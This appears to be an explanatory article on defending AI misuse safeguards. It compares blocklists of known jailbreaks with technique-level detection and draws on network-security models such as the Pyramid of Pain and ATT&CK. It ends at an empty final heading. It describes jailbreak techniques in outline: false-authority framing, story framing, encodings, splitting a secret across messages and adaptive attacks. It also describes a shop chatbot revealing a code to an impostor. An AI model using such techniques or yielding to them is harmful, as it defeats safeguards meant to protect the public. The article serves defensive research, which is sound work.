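# Defending AI safeguards against attacker techniques instead of known bad inputs

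## What is the difference between blocking a known bad input and blocking a technique?

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from helping someone do harm. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, focus their safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on serious cyberattacks. Some users try to get around these safeguards with a jailbreak, which is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block.

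A developer that learns of a jailbreak can store its text as a known bad input and block whatever closely matches it, a defence called a blocklist. The developer can instead try to recognise the technique, which is the reusable method that the text used to get past the safeguard. Many other texts, called variants, could use the same technique just as well. Network-security specialists drew a similar line earlier, between the traces that an attack leaves and the attacker's methods.

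### Where safeguards sit

The earliest safeguards act during training. Developers can filter dangerous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns the material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice in an industry association of AI developers, lists the drawbacks of filtering: much of biology and computer security is useful to defenders as well as attackers, a model can sometimes piece together what was removed, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the conversation. Developers therefore also train models to refuse, using examples of declined requests and rewarding acceptable answers. This leaves the knowledge in place, so a model that declines a direct request may still comply when the user rephrases it, splits it into steps or sets it in another context.

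Other safeguards work while the model is in use. A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or internal signals and determines whether to block. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier can check the reply as it forms and stop it partway. Simpler tools search for fixed patterns of characters. They are fast and consistent, but they miss anything that depends on context. Internal signals, or activations, are the intermediate numerical values that a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that works on those values. Probes take little compute and may detect a problem when the text looks innocent, but developers usually have to retrain them for each new model version. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds another monitoring point, the chain of thought, which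 is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

The last group of safeguards applies to user accounts. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how penalties typically escalate. A user who repeatedly triggers an input filter may receive a warning, then reduced access or a ban. Developers also control who can use a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the same underlying model in June 2026 as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners working on cyberdefence.

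Each of these layers fails sometimes, so developers stack them, which is called defence in depth. Stacking helps only to the extent that the layers fail on different inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs. An attacker can still build an attack one layer at a time, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such attacks got past several layers.

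### How researchers measure jailbreaks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets real help. Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen inputs and outputs and are trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%. Such figures depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues report that, in developers' own results for prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. OpenAI accounts for this in its test of repeated attacks by passing a model only if it resists all *n* attempts in a given budget.

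Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as one with an attack success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information. He is concerned with harmful projects that need many exchanges with the model, for which a single harmful answer would not be much use.

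An attack is either static, if the attacker fixes it in advance, or adaptive, if it changes in response to how the target behaves. Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks "dynamic", distinguish the two by whether the attack uses feedback from the target. By their definition, an attack is still static if a language model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's answer, or if the attacker wrote the second message of a conversation beforehand.

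The distinction has a large effect on results. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two existing defences against two adaptive attacks and found that a guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. For prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small open model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on forty cases picked as vulnerable, so the gap may somewhat overstate the attacker's advantage.

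A safeguard could bring every one of these rates to zero by refusing everything, but it would then also block legitimate requests, which are called false positives. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives. It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In OpenAI's biology tests, a newer model handled 99.8% of the most severe prompts safely, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, but it also refused 2.2% of benign prompts, up from 1.1%.

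### Four levels of recognition

A defence can recognise an attack by its exact text, its similarity to text already seen, its technique, or the harmful help the user wants. An invented example shows how these differ.

An online shoe shop runs a chatbot whose instructions contain a staff discount code that it must not reveal. A customer writes that she started work at the shop this morning, cannot get into the staff page and needs the code for the person in front of her. The bot gives her the code. She posts her message on a forum, where the shop's engineers find it.

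Their quickest fix is to block any message that exactly matches hers. This stops everyone who copies it word for word from the forum, and honest customers never notice. But the match fails if someone changes "this morning" to "yesterday".

To catch close variants, the engineers score each incoming message for similarity to the stored one and block anything above a threshold. Typos and swapped synonyms no longer get a message past the block. But if a customer poses as an area manager doing an audit, his message may share hardly a phrase with the original and score too low to be blocked. If the engineers lower the threshold enough to catch it, they also block real new employees who have ordinary questions about the staff page.

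The two impostors use the same technique, a false claim of authority. A check that blocks this technique should stop the area manager, and the auditor and software contractor who come after him. It has to consider both the claim and its purpose, because real staff also write to the bot, and "I work here" is harmless in a question about opening hours. The check doesn't stop another customer who asks for a bedtime story in which a shopkeeper reads the code aloud, because that technique involves no claim of authority.

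Finally, the engineers can ignore how the customer asks and check each reply for the code. This stops both the story and all the impostors. A customer might still ask for one character per message, so that no single reply contains the code.

| What the customer tries | Exact text | Close variant | Technique (false authority) | Help sought (code in the reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forum message, copied | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
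| The forum message with a few words changed | Escapes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A new message from an "area manager" | Escapes | Escapes | Stopped | Stopped |
| A bedtime story containing the code | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Stopped |
| One character of the code per message, no false claim | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes, unless the check covers the whole conversation |

The table assumes that every check works perfectly, which makes the last column look better than it would in practice. A discount code is a fixed string that the bot never has a good reason to print, whereas help with a cyberattack has no fixed form, and much of it is also the daily work of security professionals. Anthropic observes that attacks differ from legitimate security work in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which any defence that looks only for harm has to find out somehow.

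These levels are separate from the layers described earlier. An input classifier, for instance, might respond to familiar wording, to a technique or to the help sought, and its developer may not know which. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper that proposes its own jailbreak defence, warns that detectors trained on collected attacks can do well on similar attacks but lag behind new prompt patterns, or rely on incidental features of the collection. If the shop's engineers train a classifier on five hundred false claims of authority and nearly all of them mention a till, the classifier may learn to detect mentions of a till. The engineers would then believe they had covered a technique when they had only built a matcher of close variants.

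People who test commercial models already assume that reusing the exact text of a known attack is weak. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated wordings. They report that the underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt.

### Counting combinations

Attackers can also combine techniques. Timm and colleagues call a single technique a primitive and a combination of two or more a composite. They use the term variant for an input that is ready to send to a model, with every detail of wording and format settled.

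Suppose that the shop bot's attackers have 10 framings (the new employee, the bedtime story and so on), 5 encodings (writing the request backwards, for example) and 20 languages, and that every attack uses one of each. The number of combinations is

10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000,

while the number of separate things to recognise is

10 + 5 + 20 = 35.

An eleventh framing would add 100 combinations but only one item to the list of parts. A blocklist of exact texts would need more than 1,000 entries to cover every combination, because users can word each one in many ways.

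The calculation holds only if recognising each part is enough to recognise the combination, which may not be true. A classifier that catches the bogus employee framing in English and handles ordinary Portuguese well may still miss the same framing in Portuguese. An encoding can hide the framing completely unless some component decodes the message first. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test composed jailbreaks and extend their mitigations to cover them.

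A developer shouldn't block all 35 items outright, either. Portuguese is not an attack, and a bot that refused all bedtime stories would annoy people for no benefit. With languages and encodings, the defence mostly has to recognise the underlying request, while with framings it has to weigh the framing against what the user wants. The count also leaves out effort, since a developer might need thousands of examples to teach a classifier one framing, whereas adding a blocklist entry takes almost no work.

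### Which level should organise the defence?

One system can use all four levels. The shop can run the exact match first because it takes little compute, pass the remaining inputs to a classifier for false authority, and then check each reply for the code. The developer still has to decide which level should organise data collection, training, testing and incident response.

What developers choose to block determines what counts as one entry in their data: a message, a technique with many generated variants (and some legitimate messages that resemble them), or a type of forbidden help. The choice also affects training. Developers commonly use adversarial training, in which they find or generate attacks and train the model to withstand them. The Frontier Model Forum regards it as a baseline that can turn into a cat-and-mouse game and may miss novel attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt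 Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* attributes part of this brittleness to generated examples that cover too few attack strategies. If so, adding more examples of a strategy already in the training set would help little.

Current testing combines checks for known inputs with checks for techniques. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression tests, which check that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds remain covered, alongside fresh attempts to break the model. Half of OpenAI's fixed set of test prompts came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data, which gives some indication of whether the defence extends beyond the attacks it was trained on. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, groups attacks by the technique that gets them past a model's safety controls. Its first release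 aims to include at least one type of attack from each of eight categories. This avoids leaving out a whole category, but results for one type are weak evidence about the other types in the same category.

The choice has had its most visible consequences in incident response. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It argued that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do, but it still trained a new classifier against the reported behaviour. The classifier blocks the specific technique in the report in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not measure how well it blocks similar techniques. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new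 classifier flags ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

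## What does network security show about forcing attackers to change technique?

Network defenders faced this choice long before AI developers did. Intruders who break into a company's computers leave traces, called indicators, such as the files they copied there and the internet addresses their programs contacted. Defenders share lists of indicators so that other companies can block them. Intruders can replace most indicators easily. Their methods are harder for defenders to recognise, but may also be much harder for intruders to give up. The case for defending against techniques rests largely on this second point, which the practitioner David Bianco turned into a diagram in 2013.

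### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it called APT1 and linked to a unit of the Chinese army. The appendices listed the group's domain names and described how more than forty of its tools behaved. Bianco, in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), observed that defenders were loading the domain names into their systems but paying little attention to the tools, so he ranked the kinds of indicator by how much trouble attackers have when defenders detect and block each one.

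File hashes are at the bottom. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Two different files almost never share one, so a match is very reliable. But changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and so many hashes circulate that Bianco thinks they are often not worth tracking. IP addresses, the numeric addresses of machines on the internet, are next, and attackers can change them with very little effort. Domain names take slightly more work to change because somebody has to register, pay for and host them, and a new one can take a day or two to become visible everywhere.

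The middle level covers artifacts, the distinctive marks that an attacker's activity leaves in network traffic or on a machine. For example, an attacker's scanning program might send websites a browser name that has one space too many. If the defender blocks every request with that name, the attacker has to work out how the program was detected and then fix it. The fix may be trivial, but it takes some time. Tools come above artifacts. If a defender can recognise a program in enough different ways, the attacker has to find or write another and learn to use it. Bianco also puts fuzzy hashes at this level. These give similar values for similar files, much as the shoe shop's engineers scored messages for similarity to a stored one.

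Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the attacker's ways of working, are at the top. One example is pass-the-hash, in which an intruder logs in with a stored, scrambled form of a password without learning the password. Many programs can do this, so blocking one leaves the others available. A defender who can spot the behaviour in Windows logs catches them all. The attacker must then learn to do something else, which Bianco considers the most time-consuming thing a defender can force an attacker to do. Attackers who face this across many of their TTPs can give up or reinvent themselves "from scratch", and he suspects that giving up would look attractive.

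Bianco adds the conditions that the defender must respond quickly enough to deny attackers the use of whatever was detected, and must do so across a wide variety of TTPs. Blocking one technique may do little to slow an intruder who already knows three others, because switching requires no learning. Bianco based the ranking on his experience and did not measure how long any of these changes take.

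### How ATT&CK arranges techniques

Bianco's top level is a single box with no list of what belongs in it. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, began compiling such a list in the same year. The list, called ATT&CK, describes how intruders behave and draws mainly on public reports of real incidents.

In MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tactic is the reason for an action, such as getting login credentials. A technique is how the attacker pursues that goal, such as by copying credentials out of the operating system. A sub-technique is more specific and might name the part of Windows that holds the credentials. A procedure is how someone actually did it, down to the scripting language. One procedure can involve several techniques, as a composite jailbreak does.

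The first public version of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue had 96 techniques under 9 tactics in 2015 (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). By October 2026, the part that covers company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). This increase doesn't reliably show how fast intruders invent techniques, because the first version dealt mainly with Windows and MITRE has since added macOS, Linux and cloud services. The count also depends on how MITRE organises the catalogue. It introduced sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others described one narrow behaviour. In April 2026, it split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

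Even so, the list of techniques is short compared with the software and files that use them. The October release covers 842 pieces of software that intruders have used against company networks. *Pyramid of Pain and AI*, a 2026 trade article in Virtualization Review, puts the number of new malicious files at about 560,000 a day. No defender can write an entry for each of those files, but a large security team could plausibly work through 227 techniques.

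Strom and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. They consider it unrealistic to cover every technique, or even every variation of a single technique, because defenders often cannot know in advance all the ways someone might carry it out.

### Scoring how hard a detection is to evade

A detection rule labelled with an ATT&CK technique can still depend on something an attacker can easily change, such as a file name. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed a scoring method, Summiting the Pyramid, to identify such rules. It reorganises Bianco's levels into five and scores each rule by what an attacker would have to do to avoid triggering it.

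| Level | What the rule looks for | Example | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values that attackers change at will | A file hash, file name or IP address | Rename the file or alter one byte |
| 2 | Features of a tool that the attacker brings | Command options written into the tool's code | Edit the code and rebuild the tool |
| 3 | Features of a tool already on the machine | Command options of a built-in Windows program | Manage without that tool, which is hard to modify |
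| 4 | Behaviour common to some ways of carrying out the technique | A change to one particular field in the company's account directory | Carry out the technique in a substantially different way |
| 5 | Behaviour that no way of carrying it out can avoid | A new entry where Windows records scheduled tasks | Use another technique |

Each score also has a letter showing where in the computer the sensor sits: A for applications, U for user mode, where ordinary programs run, and K for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Attackers can sometimes evade a sensor in an outer layer by having their program send its requests directly to a deeper layer.

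The Center scores a rule that detects ADFind, a program that intruders use to look up accounts and computers on a company network. The rule raises an alert when a program's file name ends in "adfind.exe" and its command contains one of five words typical of the tool. Those words rank at level 2 because an attacker would have to alter the source code to remove them. The file name ranks at level 1 because anyone can rename a file. The rule needs both matches, so an attacker can evade it just by renaming the file, and the whole rule scores 1U.

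The Center then replaces the file name in the rule with the original name stored in the program's header. This change to one field raises the rule to 2U, since the attacker now has to edit or rebuild the program to avoid detection. The gain is useful, but the rule still detects a specific tool, so an intruder who uses another program for the same job will not trigger it.

*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains how to reach the upper levels. Defenders look for a spanning set, a set of observable events that occurs however someone carries out the technique. If several sets qualify, they choose the one most specific to malicious behaviour, but put resistance to evasion first. Finally, they write exceptions for known harmless cases. These exceptions must depend on values that attackers cannot easily change, or attackers can use them to avoid detection.

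To find a spanning set, defenders need to know the different ways to carry out the technique. An intruder who wants Windows to run a program at set times can create a scheduled task with PowerShell, from the command line, through an XML file or by editing the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls each of these an implementation. A defender whose rules detect two of eight known implementations has 2/8 coverage, although a simple chart of ATT&CK coverage might show the technique as fully covered.

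Bianco's diagram ranks only the difficulty for the attacker, but the defender's work also tends to get harder towards the top. The Center's *Definitions* state that rules based on hashes produce few false positives, while precision is harder to achieve higher up. At level 3, the attacker uses a tool that belongs to the organisation under attack and that its own staff use every day. For example, Strom and colleagues describe ipconfig, a Windows program that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to find out where they are on the network, but technicians also run it to fix connections. An alert for every use would overwhelm the security team, so Strom and colleagues suggest that recording its use without an alert may be enough.

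The Center's *Ambiguous Techniques* (2025) addresses this problem for attacks that rely on ordinary system tools. It recommends judging an event by its context, including the chain of actions it belongs to, because people who write detection rules have to infer motive from logs.

The Center defines robustness as the effort an attacker needs to evade a rule, including time and money. Its levels rank that effort but don't measure it in hours or dollars. A level 4 rule is not necessarily twice as hard to evade as a level 2 rule, and the difference could be an afternoon of work or several months. Finding out whether attackers behave as the pyramid suggests requires records of what they did.

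### How much do indicator lists catch?

Many companies buy or download threat intelligence, which includes feeds of newly discovered indicators. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), which compares such feeds, calls it entirely reasonable to think that up-to-date information about known threats should help recipients withstand future attacks. A feed can only do this if it includes a good share of the indicators that attackers are using and delivers them in time.

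In *A Different Cup of TI?*, Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared the indicators from two leading commercial providers with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Different customers and regions might explain some of that, so the researchers also looked at 22 attacker groups that both providers claimed to track. Even for those groups, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both commercial feeds, the slower provider listed it about a month after the other on average.

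These figures do not measure how long attackers keep an indicator, because the two companies may have watched different victims and an attacker may use hundreds of addresses at once. Even so, a customer of one company lacked most of what the other knew about the same attackers. The delay also matters because, by Bianco's estimate, a new domain name takes a day or two to become visible across the internet, so an attacker could have replaced one many times within a month. The study supports his low opinion of the indicators at the bottom of the pyramid but provides no evidence about the top.

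### How long do attackers keep an exploit?

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, provide evidence from higher up Bianco's pyramid. They studied exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a particular software flaw. An exploit is closer to what Bianco calls a tool than to a technique, since attackers can use the same general method with many exploits. But writing a new one takes expertise and time, so the study shows how attackers behave when change is difficult.

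Security standards commonly assume that attackers will sooner or later use every flaw available to them. Allodi and colleagues point out that real attacks concentrate on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in vulnerability databases. They explain this with a model of mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary machines and pay a high fixed cost for each new exploit. Suppose that there are N machines and that an attacker's current exploits work on a share θ of them. If owners patch their machines at a rate λ, the number still open to attack after time t is

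N × θ × e^(−λt).

The attacker can pay C for another exploit, which would raise the share within reach from θ to θ′. Let r be the income from each machine and δ the discount rate, which measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The best time to add the exploit is then

T* = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ′ − θ) × N ].

A higher cost C makes the attacker wait longer before adding the exploit. More income per machine, or more newly reachable machines, makes the attacker add it sooner. The formula applies only when C is high enough for the bracket to be at least 1. As C approaches zero, the attacker may add the exploit at any time, even if it brings in few new machines, and the model reduces to the standard one, in which the attacker uses everything.

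The term (θ′ − θ) × N implies that attackers who dislike unnecessary work should have one exploit per software version. Suppose 300,000 machines run version 5 of a program, 200,000 run version 6, and an attacker has an exploit that works on all the version 5 machines. An exploit for a second flaw in version 5 would add no machines, whereas one for version 6 would add 200,000. Pairs of successive attacks should therefore most often use the same flaw, less often different flaws in different versions, and almost never different flaws in the same version.

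The researchers tested this on data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from more than a million machines, with up to three years of attacks for each. They paired successive attacks on similar machines and recorded which flaw each attack targeted and how many days separated them. Symantec's products had recognised the attacks by 1,573 signatures, but the researchers discarded 112 because each could refer to more than one flaw. Their statistical analysis used 2,324,500 rows of paired attacks.

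Attackers most often reused the same flaw, and this held for every kind of software. For about 800 days, a machine was more likely to receive another attack on the old flaw than an attack on a new one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, around 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the research, also concluded that attackers replace an exploit after about two years.

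The rest of the predicted order held less well. On servers, attackers exploited a second flaw in the same version about as often as a flaw in a different version. For Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, the order was reversed, but a single pair of flaws in version 7 caused the entire reversal. The published exploit code for one of these flaws was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names, so it took almost no work to write.

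There are other reasons for caution. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines a pair of attacks reached. The data date from 2013 or before and come from one company's customers. Nobody could link the attacks to individuals, so the pattern might have arisen because only a few people could write exploits, or because attackers had trouble finding suppliers. Allodi and colleagues think the competitive underground market for exploits makes a shortage of skilled people unlikely. Their model also leaves out specialists who pick a few valuable targets. Criminals who attack chip-and-PIN bank cards, for example, update their small set of exploits quickly.

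### Is change costly, or does the old method still work?

Attackers may keep an exploit for years because a new one is hard to develop, or because the old one still works. Blocking the exploit hurts attackers who would struggle to replace it, but those who merely had no reason to change might have a new one within days.

The work-averse model includes both causes, and the Symantec data do not separate them well. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which owners could take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems, so an attacker with an old exploit still had plenty of targets. Symantec's software had also recognised every attack in the data. Attackers kept using these exploits for years even though a leading antivirus company could detect them, presumably because many other machines lacked that protection. Detection hurts an attacker only if it makes the method fail against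 a large share of the intended targets.

The Internet Explorer pair is the best evidence for the role of effort. Attackers used both exploits even though they affected the same version of the browser, and the obvious difference from other software is that the additional exploit took almost no extra effort. This fits the idea that effort normally holds attackers back, but one pair is not enough to tell how strongly.

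A better test would be to block a technique everywhere at once and time how long attackers took to come back with another. Allodi and colleagues' model assumes that attackers can keep an old exploit working with negligible effort, because software can disguise malicious code automatically within minutes. Allodi and colleagues add that they would have to revise their assumptions at least partly if defenders widely adopted detection that recognised any variant of the same attack. A successful technique-level defence would do that, so their model can't be used to predict how attackers would respond to one.

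### What changes when attackers use AI?

Bianco's ranking and the Symantec data date from long before AI models could write capable software. Virtualization Review argues that AI now lets attackers change tools, set up new infrastructure and adopt new techniques very quickly, so the bottom of the pyramid "is breaking down". By the time an analyst has identified and labelled a malicious file or address, attackers have switched to another. The article recommends that defenders put most of their effort into detecting techniques and behaviours, because those last when everything else changes.

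That advice fits poorly with the article's point that attackers also adopt new techniques faster. If AI speeds up change at every level, defending at the top of the pyramid keeps its advantage only as long as attackers take longer to replace techniques than files and addresses. The article gives no measurements of how long either takes.

The work-averse model suggests that AI changes little by making old code easier to disguise, because that already took almost no effort. The main effect is that defenders have more hashes to ignore. Making new exploits easier to develop would matter much more, because attackers would switch to them sooner. In the extreme case, they would add new exploits even when they had little to gain, as they did with the two Internet Explorer exploits.

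MITRE has started to document attackers' use of AI. Its October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. These entries don't show whether AI helps attackers abandon a blocked technique sooner.

One recent example fits the older pattern, in which attackers create many variants of the same technique. In a ClickFix attack, a fake "prove you are human" test tricks visitors into running a harmful command on their own computers. Virtualization Review reports that the method became popular in 2025 and has since developed many variants, including some for Macs and phones. All of them still depend on persuading the victim to run the command.

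### The AI Security Pyramid of Pain

In *The AI Security Pyramid of Pain* (2024), Ward, Harguess and colleagues at the security company Cranium AI adapted Bianco's diagram for protecting AI systems. Their version has six layers. The lowest is data integrity, which means keeping training data and model weights accurate and free from tampering. The second is system performance, where a drop in accuracy may reveal an attack. The third covers the tools attackers use to produce deceptive inputs, and the fourth covers the inputs themselves, from visual patterns that fool image recognition to prompt injection. The fifth is data provenance, the record of where data and models came from. TTPs are at the top, as in Bianco's diagram.

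Despite its name, this pyramid sorts threats to an AI system, many of which do not involve misuse by the system's own users. It does not rank ways of recognising a jailbreak. In the shoe shop, the message copied from the forum, the reworded copy and the area manager's new message would all belong to the fourth layer, although some are much harder to catch than others. The pyramid would not help an engineer choose between a blocklist and a classifier for false claims of authority.

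The order of the layers is also hard to interpret as a ranking of how much effort attackers need. Ward and colleagues place data provenance above adversarial inputs, but they do not show that evading a provenance check takes more effort than writing a new deceptive input. The paper lists audit trails as a measure for both data integrity, the lowest layer, and data provenance, the fifth. It reports no measurements. It keeps Bianco's general claim that static signatures are easy to set up and quickly become obsolete, while behaviour-based defences need more resources and are harder for attackers to adapt to.

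A pyramid for jailbreaks would more naturally follow the levels of recognition in the shop example, with exact texts at the bottom, close variants above them and techniques at the top. Whether attackers would find it harder to adapt when defenders block the higher levels is an empirical question.

### What has to hold for language models

Bianco's argument carries over to language models only if jailbreak techniques are few, costly to replace and visible to the defender.

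In network security, the operating system helps limit the number of techniques available to attackers. No matter how an intruder creates a scheduled task, Windows has to record it in a particular place, which makes a level 5 rule possible. A language model accepts any text, and no part of it is known to record every false claim of authority. A list of techniques might still work if attackers mostly recombine a limited set. If they can keep inventing new ones, the list will fall behind as a blocklist does, though more slowly.

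How much a forced change of technique hinders attackers depends on how much effort their next best option takes, and that option may be to copy somebody else. According to Allodi and colleagues, mass attackers seldom develop their own exploits and instead take them from a shared pool, sometimes by renting them. A jailbreak posted on a public forum can spread in the same way, so many people may be able to use what took one person weeks to develop. Failure may also set chatbot attackers back less than network intruders. An intruder who sets off an alarm risks losing access to the network, while a chatbot user whose request is refused can often try again immediately, unless the developer restricts the account.

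A developer that runs a model on its own servers has one advantage over network defenders: it can update the safeguards for all users at once, without waiting months for millions of owners to install a patch. An old jailbreak can therefore stop working overnight, so the two-year life of a typical exploit is no guide to how long a jailbreak will last. A developer loses this advantage if it releases the model's weights for download, because it cannot recall the copies, and a jailbreak that worked on them will keep working.

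Network defenders and AI developers also differ in what they can see. According to Virtualization Review, encryption hides the content of most network traffic, and the usual monitoring software sees little of what happens inside a web browser, where many attacks now take place. A developer that hosts its own model can inspect every input and output, but it may still miss a technique that an attacker spreads over several conversations or accounts, or one that involves another company's model.

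An AI developer who can see the text may also fail to recognise an attack in it, since the shoe shop's impostors and its real new employees may send much the same message. When someone runs ipconfig, a company's security team can look up whose computer it is and what else happened on it that day. An AI developer often knows little about the person typing beyond the conversation, and an attacker can make up most of that.

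## How well does blocking known jailbreaks work?

To block known jailbreaks, a developer needs only a record of past attacks and a way to compare new inputs with them. The developer doesn't have to know much about the user, judge their motives, or understand why an attack worked.

### From an observed attack to a block

Developers have to find attacks before they can block them, and many attacks are public. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted over about a year on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, or added to open datasets. Other attacks reach developers through bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, or turn up in their own conversation records. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company required 30-day retention of customer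 data for that model so that it could study and mitigate jailbreaks, even though this harmed its relations with customers.

Staff then have to check whether a reported jailbreak is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in the week Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

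The next step is to remove duplicates, because people repost and lightly edit the same prompts. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by edit distance, the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Their 1,405 prompts required 986,310 comparisons, which is little work for a computer. The researchers linked prompts with a similarity above 0.5, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 131 groups. An analyst can read one or two prompts from each group instead of all 1,405. But edit distance groups prompts by wording, so prompts in different groups may well use the same technique.

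The developer can then match new inputs against the stored ones. Exact matching needs the least computing. Matching by meaning needs somewhat more, because a small model first has to convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which equals 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. This can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. It can also catch innocent users. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts had embeddings close to those of ordinary prompts in which people asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story.

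The slowest option is to retrain a classifier on the collected attacks. The classifier also needs legitimate messages to learn the difference, and the developer has to choose how confident it must be before it blocks a message. Each retraining can change the classifier's decisions on inputs unrelated to the new attack, so the developer has to test it again on normal traffic.

How quickly a block can go live also depends on whether users will notice it. Anthropic explained that it had hidden a different Fable 5 safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time (quoted in Willison, 2026). A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, so the company could release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic then decided that hiding it had been wrong and made it visible. People can also probe a narrow block on a known jailbreak,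 since anyone who sees a refusal knows to try something else.

Even so, a blocklist has practical advantages. If a customer complains about a blocked message, an engineer can find the stored attack it matched and delete that entry if it was a mistake. It is harder to remove the effect of one training example from a retrained classifier. A blocklist also works against people who copy known jailbreaks but can't write their own, and there may be many of them.

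### How long do public jailbreaks circulate?

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once. The researchers conclude that most people who share jailbreaks are amateurs. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 prompts over 250 days.

About 91% of the groups of similar prompts contained fewer than nine prompts. These small groups circulated for an average of 42 days, typically on two sites, while the larger groups averaged 208 days and spread to seven sites. The researchers suspect that people copy and adapt the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear. A blocklist updated monthly would therefore miss a typical small group for much of the time it circulates, but would still catch a large group for most of that time.

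These periods measure how long people kept posting similar prompts, not how long the prompts worked or how many people used them. The data also cover only about a year, so they can't show a group lasting much longer than that. Some groups stayed out of public view for months. One took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its members asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, where developers might find them. A developer who collects only from open forums would have started blocking that group's prompts nearly five months late.

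More recent evidence suggests that some prompts stay around for years. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports that a study by the security company Bitsight, which ran from July 2025 to July 2026, found prompts from 2023 still circulating. One was a free ChatGPT jailbreak in a criminal forum post that had been active since 2023. Stevens adds that many of the early copy-and-paste prompts did not work. The study also found users moving on to automatic retries, disguised wording and tests across several models. The study includes no estimate of the share of attackers who still rely on old text, so the argument that many users copy old prompts is plausible but lacks a good figure to support it.

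### When OpenAI blocked the old prompts

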